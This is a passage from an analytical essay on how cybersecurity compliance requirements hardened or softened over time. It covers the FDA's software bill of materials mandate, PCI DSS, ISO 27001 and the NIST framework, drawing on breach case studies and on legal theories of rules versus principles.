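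In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a program that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them, spread through Windows computers around the world, affecting hospital systems and some medical devices. A hospital facing such an attack needs to know which of its machines run the vulnerable software, and it often cannot tell by looking at them.

In 2017, a government task force on health care security recommended that medical devices come with a bill of materials, a list of their components. According to the National Law Review, the list was meant to let hospitals find out quickly whether their devices were at risk. Greg Walden, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, then asked the Department of Health and Human Services to plan for bills of materials covering all medical devices. Fierce Healthcare reported that Walden called medical technology a "black box"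 but conceded that more information would not solve every problem. The blog Consumer Privacy World (2017) connected his request to the task force's report and to the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of that year.

The FDA's 2018 *Medical Device Safety Action Plan* listed cybersecurity as one of five aims and acknowledged that some of its proposals might need new legal authority or funding. One such proposal was a power to require a software bill of materials in submissions, as quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. RAPS reported that AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, also raised the possible need for new authority in its comments.

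In October 2018 the FDA published a draft revision, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2018), which recommended a machine-readable "cybersecurity bill of materials" covering both hardware and software. The draft also divided devices into two tiers. The higher tier was for devices, such as infusion pumps, pacemakers and dialysis machines, that could connect to another product or a network and could directly harm several patients if attacked.

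The FDA Law Blog's *Cybersecurity Déjà Vu* (2018) noted that the FDA's draft guidance had grown from 7 pages to 24 and might count as prescriptive. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Proposed changes to FDA guidance for the content of premarket submissions*, wrote that industry had not embraced the bill of materials, but that the FDA had now made clear for the first time that it expected manufacturers to create one and give it to customers. The FDA never finalized this draft and published a different one in April 2022.

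### Agreeing on the fields

While the FDA was drafting, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, was working out what a software bill of materials should contain for any kind of software. In 2018 it brought together software makers, buyers and other experts, who wrote the documents while the agency acted as a neutral host.

President Biden's Executive Order 14028, of 12 May 2021, gave the department 60 days to publish minimum elements for a bill. The department published them on 12 July, drawing on three years of the group's work. They consisted of the seven fields, along with advice on how often to update a bill and how to mark gaps in it. The department also named three machine-readable formats already in use: SPDX, CycloneDX and SWID tags. It stressed that the minimum elements created no new federal requirements.

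### What section 524B requires

The FDA then asked Congress for the power it had considered in 2018. It wanted to require manufacturers to provide a bill of materials and ensure a device could be patched before they sold it, and to have a policy for disclosing flaws after sale. Suzanne Schwartz, an FDA official, tied the request to the 2018 plan, according to 24x7, a magazine for people who maintain hospital equipment.

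A bill called the PATCH Act covered the same ground. Its text became section 3305 of a large spending law signed on 29 December 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes advice on cybersecurity info to include in device submissions*. That section added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* contains the text, which requires the maker of a "cyber device" to do the following:

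1. **Submit a plan** to monitor, identify and address flaws found after the device goes on sale, including procedures for disclosing them.
2. **Maintain secure processes** that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and issue patches. Ordinary unacceptable flaws need patches on a "reasonably justified regular cycle". Critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks need them as soon as possible.
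3. **Provide a software bill of materials** that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.
4. **Meet any further requirements** that the FDA sets by regulation.

A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA reads the internet condition broadly. A pump with a USB port qualifies even if technicians use the port only briefly for servicing, because somebody could connect the pump to the internet.

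The law took effect on 29 March 2023. The next day, the FDA (2023) announced in the Federal Register that until 1 October it would generally not refuse a submission solely for lacking the new information and would work with the maker instead. Schwartz wrote in *CDRH Recognizes 10-Year Anniversary of Cybersecurity Program* (2023) that the FDA expected makers to have had enough time to prepare by that date. By then the FDA had more than doubled its dedicated cybersecurity staff in three years.

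Since October 2023, the FDA has been able to turn away a submission that lacks a software bill of materials before judging the device itself. It can also reject a device for weak security after a full review. The FDA gives the example of alarm software for a central nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. If the maker could not supply adequate data, the FDA would probably find the software not equivalent to the product already on sale, and the maker could not sell it by that route.

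Section 524B covers new submissions, so it does not by itself require software bills of materials for the devices hospitals already own. An older device comes under the law when its maker changes it in a way that needs a new submission. Even a new sterilisation method can require one, although the FDA asks for less security information when a change is unlikely to affect security.

### The guidance since 2023

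The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023) replaced the 2014 guidance on 27 September 2023, four days before the refusal policy changed. The FDA had dropped the two tiers and limited the bill of materials to software. The June 2025 version added a section on how to comply with 524B. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, updated the references to match the new quality regulation based on ISO 13485. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), the FDA treated this as a minor revision.

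The current text runs to more than 50 pages and recommends far more evidence than the 2014 version. Makers should submit a threat model, which is a structured study of how an attacker could harm the device and the systems around it. They should also submit security test results and at least four views of the system's design, including one that covers how an attack on connected devices could harm many patients at once.

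The FDA's advice describes what a software bill of materials should contain, which the statute does not define. The bill should be machine-readable and include the NTIA's basic fields. For each component, the maker should also state whether anyone still maintains it and when support will end. For Squash, the pump's maker might report that Northfield Software maintains it and will stop in December 2029. The maker should identify every known flaw in the components, assess its effect on safety and describe the safeguards against it. If the maker cannot supply some of this information, it should explain why.

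The law requires a maker to provide a software bill of materials, but the fields and format are still recommendations. In practice, a maker who departs from them invites questions from the reviewer, as with the FDA's software guidance generally.

### Why "should" became "must"

WannaCry and fears about pumps and pacemakers made the idea more urgent. But section 524B came more than five years after WannaCry, and earlier reports of hacked scanners had led only to advice. The incidents better explain why officials wanted the list than why it became law.

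The FDA's own request probably mattered more, since the three powers it sought closely match the main contents of section 524B. The doubts about the agency's legal authority were also a reason to go to Congress, because a statute would settle them.

The NTIA's work made the statute easier to write. Congress could require a software bill of materials in a single line because a list of fields and several formats already existed, and makers could not easily object that the document was undefined. It also helped that the measure passed inside a spending law and covered only one industry, whose products already needed the FDA's permission. The 2012 cybersecurity bill had covered all critical infrastructure and needed its own vote. The sequence of events fits this account, but it cannot show that the measure would have failed without any one of these conditions.

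### How good the bills are, and who reads them

There is little public evidence about the software bills of materials that device makers file, partly because the FDA does not publish them. The best clues come from changes to the general rules for all software. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies, most of them foreign, replaced the 2021 minimum elements with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

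Several changes suggest where earlier bills had fallen short. CISA replaced "supplier name" with "component producer" because people could not tell whether the old term meant the developer or a distributor. Authors should now state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. Of the ten new fields, two identify the tool that produced the bill, and another records whether the author made it before, during or after the software's assembly, because the components found can differ at each stage. CISA also asks authors to correct errors promptly. It reports that more organisations now produce and use bills and that the tools have improved greatly, but wider use does not show that the bills are accurate. The new elements create no requirements, and the FDA's February guidance still refers to the NTIA's 2021 work.

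The software bill of materials was originally meant to help hospitals, but section 524B requires makers to give it to the government. The FDA only recommends that they share it with users through the device's labelling. A hospital that wants every bill in a form its software can search may have to ask for that in its purchasing contracts.

The FDA also recommends that makers track what share of identified flaws they patch, how long a patch takes, and how long the patch takes to reach all the devices in use. Those figures would be better evidence of safer devices than a count of software bills of materials.

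### Federal software attestation in 2026

Executive Order 14028 also led the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to tell agencies in September 2022 to obtain signed attestations from their software suppliers that they followed secure development practices. The government approved a common form for these attestations in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

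On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the requirement. In its memorandum, OMB criticised "unproven and burdensome" procedures that "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", as quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). It also objected that the policy neglected insecure hardware and kept agencies from tailoring their own requirements. The Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

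Steve Lipner, who directs the software industry body SAFECode, wrote in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that the form was not especially burdensome, though others in the industry had found it so. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices in NIST's framework for secure development. Lipner argued that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet that framework and produce the records in the course of its work. If so, the form added little work for careful suppliers, but it also gave buyers little information that they could not have found in the records.

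Agencies may still use the form, and each can decide whether to ask for a bill of materials. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicted more uncertainty for sellers, who may face different demands from different agencies.

OMB ended the attestation mandate in four paragraphs, but only Congress can repeal section 524B. The FDA can exempt types of device from 524B, but it must publish a list of them. A company that makes infusion pumps and payroll software must still give the FDA a software bill of materials with each new pump submission. It needs one for the payroll software only if the agency buying it requires one.

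## Whether compliance with the four frameworks reduced harm

A pump maker that files a software bill of materials has complied with section 524B even if no hospital reads it. Counts of injuries, thefts or recalls would be better evidence of safety than compliance is, but researchers have produced few such counts for any of the four frameworks, and those few are hard to interpret.

### Power's argument and a reply

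Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, set out the sceptical view in *The Audit Society* (1997). Power described how audits spread in Britain during the 1980s and 1990s, from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors cannot watch everything an organisation does, so they check its own systems of control. Organisations respond by building systems that leave records for auditors to check. The audit reassures outsiders, but that reassurance may rest more on the paperwork than on the work itself. Power also noticed that after a scandal, people blame the particular auditor or demand stricter audits, and seldom ask whether an audit could have worked.

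Defenders of audits can argue that written evidence makes false claims specific enough to punish, as in the case of MORSECORP, which reported a false security score to the Defense Department. Written evidence also allows buyers and regulators to compare firms. A compulsory checklist can force the worst firms to adopt basic safeguards, even if it does little for careful firms.

*The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) tested whether audit results help predict breaches, using the American law that makes listed companies check the controls behind their accounts. Adverse decisions on those controls under section 404 accompanied every credit card breach in the sample and about a third of breaches by insiders. In Westland's model, a negative section 404 attestation was associated with about 8.5% more breaches, while management's own reports of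 "material weakness" provided no information about breaches. The association may partly reflect auditors failing the controls because they had learned of a breach.

### PCI DSS: validated and then breached

In January 2009 Heartland Payment Systems, one of the largest American card processors, disclosed that criminals had broken into its payment system. Heartland had passed its PCI DSS assessment in each of the previous five years. According to *Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009), it was last certified in April 2008, the month before the intrusion began, and insisted that it had changed nothing significant in between. It later agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards.

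On 27 February 2008, the grocery chain Hannaford learned that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. The next day, it was certified as compliant with the payment card industry's data security standard. Yvette Clarke, who chaired a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, described the case at a March 2009 hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010). Bennie Thompson, who chaired the full committee, complained that the standard let companies "check boxes, but not necessarily be secure".

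Target was certified in September 2013. Its finance chief told senators that the retailer had met about 300 separate requirements (Mulligan, 2014, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*). On 12 November, intruders entered Target's systems with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They took about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million people, with at least 12 million people in both groups.

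Target's security software raised urgent alerts each time the intruders installed the program that would carry the data out, but the security team did not react, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The company logged more than a billion events a day, and its tools narrowed them to a few hundred for staff to review. A company in that position could show an assessor its logs, tools and review procedure and still misjudge an important alert.

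Target's network was also weak. Days after the theft became public, Target hired Verizon, whose security business assesses companies against PCI DSS, to examine it. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) later obtained the confidential results, which showed that an intruder inside the network could reach every cash register in every store. PCI DSS required two-factor authentication for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system the contractor probably used was not technically part of one. An assessment limited to the systems thought to matter may miss the route an attacker takes.

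### The industry's reply

Bob Russo, who ran the PCI Security Standards Council, testified in 2009 that it had never found a breached organisation to be in full compliance at the time of the breach. He added that a company can fall out of compliance almost immediately after a satisfactory report. Visa took the same position on Heartland, which it removed from its list of compliant providers. The blogger Dissent (2009) reported in *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland* that Visa's chief risk officer blamed a lack of continuing vigilance.

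Taken at face value, Russo's claim would be strong evidence that compliance works. If a third of all companies were fully compliant at any given time, and compliance had no effect on the risk of a breach, we would expect about three of ten breached companies to be compliant. The chance of finding none would be under 2%.

But investigators examine breached companies differently from the way assessors examine the rest. They already know that someone got in, they look where it happened, and one lapse among some 300 requirements is enough for a finding of non-compliance. The finding can also determine who pays, because Visa may waive its penalties if a forensic investigation finds no evidence of non-compliance before or during the breach, according to Visa's *Account information security program and PCI*. The retailer Genesco sued Visa to recover such penalties and maintained that it had been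 compliant when the intruders entered, according to The Fraud Practice's *Retailer Sues Visa in Attempts to Recover Fines for Data Breach*. The claim that no compliant company was ever breached also protects the standard from blame when it fails, in much the way Power described.

Some certificates are already wrong when vendors issue them. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 deliberate security faults and paid six scanning services between $250 and $2,995 a year to examine it. Scanners could in principle detect 29 of the faults from outside. All six services certified the shop while it still had serious faults, such as sending sensitive information without encryption. None of the Council-approved vendors detected that the shop was vulnerable to SQL injection, a common attack in which someone types database commands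 into a web form.

The researchers then ran a gentler scan of 1,203 real online shops and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. They did not study breaches or the on-site assessments that large merchants undergo. But small merchants rely on scans and questionnaires, and for them the finding undermines the argument that a certified shop must have been compliant at least when it was certified.

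### How many companies stay compliant

Verizon has published compliance figures for PCI DSS since 2010. They come from draft Reports on Compliance, which assessors write some months before the final annual report. Nearly all the organisations had passed an earlier assessment, so the figures measure how well organisations maintain compliance. The table uses figures from Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report*.

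| Year | Organisations meeting every requirement | Average share of requirements not met |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Full compliance fell by more than two-thirds between 2015 and 2023, yet the average organisation was missing a smaller share of the requirements at the end than at the start. An organisation that misses one requirement doesn't count as fully compliant, so the full-compliance rate exaggerates the decline. Regular security testing was the weakest area in most years, and in 2023 fewer than half of the organisations met all the requirements for it.

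The samples are also small. The 2019 figure comes from 334 validation reports from 60 countries, according to American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount*. The 2023 percentages are all consistent with a sample of 63 organisations, nine of them fully compliant, and the 2022 percentages with a sample of 34. Verizon warns that it does not know what share of the world's assessments its data covers. Its 2024 report uses data from six assessor firms, including Verizon, all of which sell assessments.

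Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, take the 2022 compliance rate of 32.4% as a sign of weak enforcement. They find that compliance with PCI DSS is far lower than with American health privacy rules and two European laws, and that PCI DSS penalties are orders of magnitude smaller than those under the European laws. They recommend an independent supervisor, partly to reduce conflicts of interest. This makes sense because the card brands write the rules, impose the penalties and benefit from the claim that breached firms had fallen out of compliance. But the 2022 rate probably represents 11 companies out of 34, which is weak support for a claim about the whole industry.

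An early Verizon study found only 22% of organisations compliant at their first review, according to Security Magazine. The rest had to fix something before they could pass, which supports the argument that audits make weaker firms adopt minimum practices. The evidence therefore slightly favours the reply to Power for large merchants, but it favours Power for small merchants with a scan certificate.

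Neither kind of evidence measures fraud. Clarke's hearing included one example that did, but it concerned a change of technology. Britain began moving to chip cards in 2004, and by 2007 losses on transactions had fallen 67%, from £219 million to £73 million. Some of the crime moved abroad. Counterfeit fraud against British customers rose 46% between 2006 and 2007 as thieves used the cards in countries without chips. PCI DSS has no comparable before-and-after figures, and because it applies to every business that takes cards, few businesses are available for comparison.

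### Why cause is hard to show

Companies that already take security seriously are more likely to seek a certificate, which makes certificates look more effective than they are. Other companies buy protection because they have just been attacked or are attractive targets, which makes protection look useless or even harmful. Companies also hide breaches. According to research reviewed in *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (Galvão, Coelho and Campos, 2026), reluctance to report incidents can keep regulators from learning from them.

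One study of American hospitals found that those investing more in security were more likely to suffer a breach. Another separated investments made before a breach from those made afterwards, and found that hospitals that invested beforehand were less likely to suffer one later. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, cites both studies and addresses the same timing problem across most of the Israeli private sector.

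Researchers used a compulsory government survey from 2020 and 2021 that asked companies which of 20 safeguards they had and whether they had handled a cyber attack in the past year. In the raw answers, companies with more safeguards reported more attacks. To separate safeguards added earlier from those added after an attack, the researchers looked at which companies had implemented a security guide that Israel's cyber agency published in June 2017. Of the 993 companies that knew about the guide, 384 said they had fully implemented it. Those companies had probably added safeguards before the year the survey covered.

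On simple averages, companies that had fully implemented the guide had 15.8 safeguards, against 14.7 for the others, and 42% of them reported an attack, against 49%. That is a difference of about six points per extra safeguard. Gandal and colleagues also adjusted for size, industry and other features that attract attackers. Among large, high-revenue firms using cloud services, they estimate the chance of an incident at 81% with 13 safeguards and 58% with 18, a drop of between four and five points per safeguard. For the riskiest firms, adopting six basic measures, including regular updates, two-factor login and encryption, lowered the estimated chance from 80% to 42%.

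This is the best evidence here that ordinary safeguards work, and several of the six measures appear in PCI DSS. But it rests on the assumption that the guide reduced attacks only through the listed safeguards. The researchers treat implementation as a sign that a company was vigilant, and a vigilant company may avoid trouble in other ways, such as hiring better staff. The survey also counted failed attempts as incidents. Only about a tenth of the companies that had handled an incident reported any harm, too few for the researchers to study it. No auditor checked the answers, so the study supports having safeguards but cannot show that certificates lead companies to adopt them.

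### ISO 27001: share prices in place of incidents

Researchers have studied how ISO 27001 certification affects share prices more than how it affects security. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) covers 76 ISO 27001 certifications between 2001 and 2018 and 145 awards of Cyber Essentials, a British government-backed certificate for basic protection. Share prices reacted positively to Cyber Essentials and negatively to ISO 27001. Other studies have found positive reactions to ISO 27001 certification announcements, so the results depend on the sample and the method.

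Even a consistent reaction from investors would be weak evidence of whether certification prevents breaches, because they might welcome a certificate for the contracts it wins or dislike it because it is expensive. Gandal and colleagues studied security at Norwegian electricity grid operators and found that certification had mixed effects on their technical protection.

The marketing evidence is weaker still. In *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015*, PECB, which sells certification services, presents the absence of certified companies as a reason to get certified. But by its own figures, only about 24,000 companies held the certificate in 2014, so a short list of large breaches might well include none of them even if certification did nothing to prevent breaches.

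On this evidence, Power's argument fits ISO 27001 better than PCI DSS. A management-system audit reliably reassures customers, but nobody has shown whether certified companies suffer fewer incidents than others or just as many.

### The FDA: more recalls, and more software

Recalls are the closest thing to an outcome measure for the FDA's software guidance. In *General Principles of Software Validation*, the FDA counted 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 (7.7%) to software. In 192 of those, the fault came from a change to the software after its first release. *Analysis of Safety-Critical Computer Failures in Medical Devices* (Alemzadeh et al., 2013) counted 5,294 recalls between 2006 and 2011 and attributed almost 23% to computer failures.

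The rise in recalls does not show that the guidance failed, because the later figure includes hardware and battery faults, and far more devices contained computers by then. Better records can also lead to more recalls, because a maker that can trace a fault to particular versions can recall the affected devices. A fall in recalls would also be ambiguous, since it might mean that software was safer or that makers had stopped looking for faults.

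It is also hard to judge whether a device's route to market affected harm. *Software-Related Recalls of Health Information Technology and Other Medical Devices* (Ronquillo and Zuckerman, 2017) found 627 software devices under recall between 2011 and 2015, 12 of them in the most dangerous class of recall. Eleven of those 12 had come through the 510(k) process, which is roughly what chance would produce, since 94% of devices took that route in a much earlier GAO count.

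Every maker of a given kind of device faces the same requirements, so there is no exempt group to compare them with. The best evidence for the FDA's approach still comes from individual cases, such as the Therac-25 reviewer who spotted a wrongly completed test form. That case supports the reply to Power, but nobody knows how often reviewers catch such mistakes.

### The NIST framework: nothing to count

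The NIST framework requires no certificate or report, so nobody has a list of its users. In 2020 GAO reported that most of the federal agencies responsible for critical industries could not measure how widely companies in those industries used the framework. The agencies were also not collecting information on whether it had improved security. Gandal and colleagues criticize such frameworks for guiding spending without testing whether the precautions make a breach less likely.

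Insurers could test whether the framework reduced harm, since they have both a customer's answers about its safeguards and its later claims. But they ask about particular safeguards, and a company can have all of them without using the framework. The Israeli study comes closest to a test because it also concerns government advice that companies could adopt in part or ignore. It suggests that such advice can help companies that act on it.

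Power's argument applies to the NIST framework only when a company cites it to reassure others. SolarWinds, an American software company, told customers on its website that it followed the framework. In 2020, hackers who had broken into the system that assembles its software hid malicious code in updates to its network management product, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued in October 2023, alleging that the company's internal assessments contradicted its public claims about security. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but allowed the fraud claims about the website statement to continue. The Commission dropped the case in November 2025, before a trial could decide whether the statement was false.

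## Why some requirements hardened and others did not

SolarWinds got into legal trouble over what it said about the NIST framework, whereas a retailer that skips its log reviews or a pump maker that leaves out its software bill of materials gets into trouble for the omission. The table below compares sixteen requirements from the four histories. "Act" is how specific the required act is, "evidence" is how specific the required records are, "force" is how binding the requirement is, and "checker" is who checks it. If a row does not mention a scale, that scale did not change much.

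| Requirement | Start | End | What moved | Route | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA: software documents in device submissions | 1991: a guide for reviewers; makers choose their methods | 2023: a list of documents at two levels, filed through a compulsory form | Evidence and force harder | Permission to sell | Reviewers and makers wanted a clearer text |
| FDA: design records | Before 1997: manufacturing rules do not cover design | 1997: design procedures and a design history file | Act, evidence and force harder | Regulation | General revision of the manufacturing rules |
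| FDA: design specification and traceability matrix, mid-risk devices | 2005: submit both | 2023: keep the specification on file; no separate matrix | Evidence softer | Guidance | The matrix fitted poorly with programmers' tools |
| FDA: validation of factory software | Until 2025: a set protocol and written results | 2025: full scripts only where a failure could endanger safety | Evidence softer | Guidance | Burden of records for low-risk tools |
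| FDA: software bill of materials | 2018: draft advice | 2023: a condition of sale for connected devices | Act, evidence and force harder | Act of Congress | The FDA's request for the power, after WannaCry |
| ISO 27001: security management system | 1995: a code of advice | 1998: requirements open to audit; 2005: international standard | Act, force and checker harder | Buyers' contracts | Auditors could not test a recommendation |
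| ISO 27001: risk method and choice of controls | 2005: set steps; controls come from Annex A | 2013: any consistent method; Annex A as a cross-check | Act softer | Committee revision | Move to a structure shared with other ISO standards |
| PCI DSS: log review | 2004: daily, with no printed tests | 2025: automated, with tests for each part | Evidence harder; act softer in 2013, harder in 2025 | Card contracts | Too many entries to read by hand |
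| PCI DSS: patching | 2004: every relevant patch within a month | 2024: critical patches only | Act softer, evidence harder | Card contracts | The Council restored older wording |
| PCI DSS: two-factor login | 2004: remote access | 2025: nearly all access to card data systems | No scale; the rule covers more people | Card contracts | Date set in 2022 |
| PCI DSS: software inventory | 2022: best practice | 2025: mandatory | Force harder | Card contracts | Date set in 2022 |
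| PCI DSS: customized approach | Before 2022: the stated method or a compensating control | 2022: any method that meets the objective, with four sets of evidence | Act softer, evidence harder | Card contracts | Companies asked for flexibility |
| NIST framework: outcomes | 2014: voluntary | 2017: compulsory for federal agencies | Force harder, for agencies only | Executive order | Presidential decision |
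| NIST framework: tiers | 2014: each organisation picks its own | 2024: the same | Nothing | None | None; NIST dropped draft measurements in 2017 |
| NIST SP 800-171 | 2015: a list of requirements | 2025: a score and a named official's affirmation | Evidence and force harder; checker for some contracts | Defence contracts | Auditors found unkept promises in 2019 |
| Federal software attestation | 2022: signed statements from suppliers | 2026: each agency decides | Force harder, then softer | White House memorandum | Objections to the burden |

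Age alone does not harden a requirement, since seven of the sixteen rows include some loosening and the tiers never moved. The scales also move separately, as in the row for the customized approach.

### Five explanations

Every requirement that became more binding did so because somebody could withhold something. The FDA could withhold clearance, an acquirer its card service, and a customer its business. This is close to true by definition, since a duty without a possible penalty would not count as binding. But the power to refuse only allows a requirement to harden and does not ensure that it will. Britain's c:cure certificate had government backing and strict auditors, but few buyers insisted on it. The FDA could have gone on asking every maker for a traceability matrix and chose to stop. The White House budget office had the government's purchasing power behind its software attestation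 and withdrew the mandate anyway.

Assessors had more influence on the form of the evidence, because they need something they can check the same way each time. To meet that need, BSI turned its code into requirements and the card industry put tests beside its rules. The NIST tiers fit this explanation too, because nobody assesses them. ISO's risk method does not fit, because the committee removed its fixed sequence of assets, threats and vulnerabilities even though the sequence was easy to audit and certification was well established by 2013.

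The customized approach is another exception, since assessors must devise new tests for each control. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Is the Customized Approach Right for Your Organization* explains that the Council accepted this because companies wanted to use new technologies that often did not fit the ordinary tests. The Council advised against the approach for any company that needs an assessor's help to design a control.

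An artifact is easier to require when leading firms already produce it, but this explains only some of the cases. The clearest example is the software bill of materials, since Congress did not have to invent its fields or formats. The British security code also drew on the practice of large companies. But device makers had not embraced the bill of materials in 2018, so an industry may not want to use a format that already exists. The explanation fails for the card industry's rule on payment-page scripts, which requires many shops to compile a list they have never had. It also fails for the federal attestation mandate, which lasted only about three years even though, if Lipner was right, careful suppliers already kept the relevant records.

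Public incidents explain less about which requirements hardened than people tend to assume. The Therac-25 overdoses came a few years before the FDA's first guide for software reviewers, but the law on bills of materials was slow to follow WannaCry. After Heartland's breach became public in January 2009, the next version of the card industry's standard left the log-review rule almost unchanged, and the version after that cut back the daily duty. An incident can also produce a requirement that doesn't last, as with the federal attestation, which came from an order issued about five months after the SolarWinds intrusion was discovered.

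A fixed date worked well for the card industry. The PCI Security Standards Council retired version 3.2.1 on 31 March 2024, according to its *Now Is the Time for Organizations to Adopt the Future-Dated Requirements* (2024), so companies could no longer use the old version to put off adopting the new one. The Council corrected the new version in June but kept the 2025 deadline, according to its *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*. Defence contractors also had a deadline, but some missed it while nobody was checking, and the department reportedly paused its next deadline, which was for outside certification. Companies time their spending to meet a deadline if they expect it to hold and expect somebody to check afterwards.

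None of these explanations accounts for why some requirements were loosened. In most of the rows where that happened, the people in charge of the text, or the companies that had to follow it, thought the requirement cost too much or fitted badly.

### What a rule costs and what a principle costs

Kaplow argues that rules cost more to write and principles cost more to apply, so the choice between them depends on how often a requirement comes up. Kaplow's example is the disposal of hazardous substances. Many small dry cleaners use the same fluids and could not each afford to study the effects, so it is worth specifying the permitted methods in advance. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, the study may never be worth the cost.

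Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule costs $2 million to research and write, and a principle costs $100,000. Each time a company and its assessor check whether the company complied, they spend a combined $1,000 under the rule and $20,000 under the principle, because they have to argue about what the principle requires. The rule costs $1.9 million more to write but saves $19,000 per use, so it breaks even after 100 uses.

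| Number of uses | Total cost with a rule | Total cost with a principle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.005 million | $0.2 million |
| 100 | $2.1 million | $2.1 million |
| 1,000,000 | $1.002 billion | About $20 billion |

The bottom row resembles the card industry, where huge numbers of merchants face similar problems in protecting similar data. The top row resembles frontier AI, where a handful of companies train the most capable models. If cost were the only factor, we would expect exact rules for merchants and principles for frontier developers.

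But the cost comparison between a rule and a principle depends on how often the requirement is applied, and a few companies can apply it often. If five developers each release ten models a year and must show compliance for each model, the requirement is applied 50 times a year. A rule that lasts four years is then applied 200 times and costs $2.2 million, compared with $4.1 million for the principle. If the rule goes out of date after one year, it costs $2.05 million, compared with $1.1 million for the principle. The speed of technological change can therefore matter as much as the number of companies.

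This helps account for ISO 27001, which the five explanations handled badly. Tens of thousands of organisations hold the certificate, but they range from software firms to cash machine networks, and one company's main risk may hardly matter to another. Kaplow's argument supports a rule only when the cases are similar. The customized approach also fits this argument, since the Council kept the ordinary rule for common situations and set an objective for unusual ones.

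Kaplow also measures how rule-like a requirement is by what people know in advance, whatever its wording. If everyone knows that a judge will rely on a certain government study, the study works almost as a rule. The FDA's guidance on software documents has a similar effect, because device makers know what the reviewer will look for. A precedent also turns part of a standard into a rule. Kaplow asks why authorities so often wait for a case when they could announce the answer earlier. Waiting can bring better information, but a single case may add little.

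The argument has gaps when applied to these histories. It identifies the arrangement with the lowest total cost to everyone, but a body that writes a standard may care mostly about its own costs, as Kaplow acknowledges of regulators. The calculations above also leave out harm. Kaplow expects people to comply better with rules because it costs them less to learn what the rules require, which favours rules even when cases are few. But a badly aimed rule for a dangerous technology could do harm that outweighs any saving in legal costs. Schuett and colleagues base their advice to start with principles on assumptions of this sort, including that the risks of frontier AI are poorly understood and that its developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. Small shops that take card payments probably can't cope with such uncertainty.

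### When the regulated firms supply the content

In Kaplow's account, lawmakers or adjudicators decide what a requirement means. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that the regulated organisations often decide it themselves, a process she called legal endogeneity. In *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999), she and two colleagues traced this process through grievance procedures, the internal channels for employees' complaints. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without requiring grievance procedures, but personnel professionals recommended them. Employers adopted them to cut costs and show compliance, and courts came to treat them as a sign of fairness. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed employers to defend some harassment claims by showing they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and a complaints procedure became a common way to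 show this.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal theory depended on features of the organisation that nobody could observe directly. A related article, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers did much better when judges relied on the structures uncritically. Part of that gap may arise because judges look less hard at an employer's procedures when the employee's case is weak.

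For *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance tools, and found the same process under way in privacy law. For example, the periodic assessments that the Federal Trade Commission orders after a settlement could rest on statements from the company's own officers. Waldman argues that this let Facebook mislead the Commission for years.

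Ohio's safe harbour and the FDA's acceptance of signed declarations of conformity both leave room for this sort of deference. Edelman and colleagues found judges most deferential when ruling on things that are hard to observe, and it is hard for a court to observe how secure a company was before a breach.

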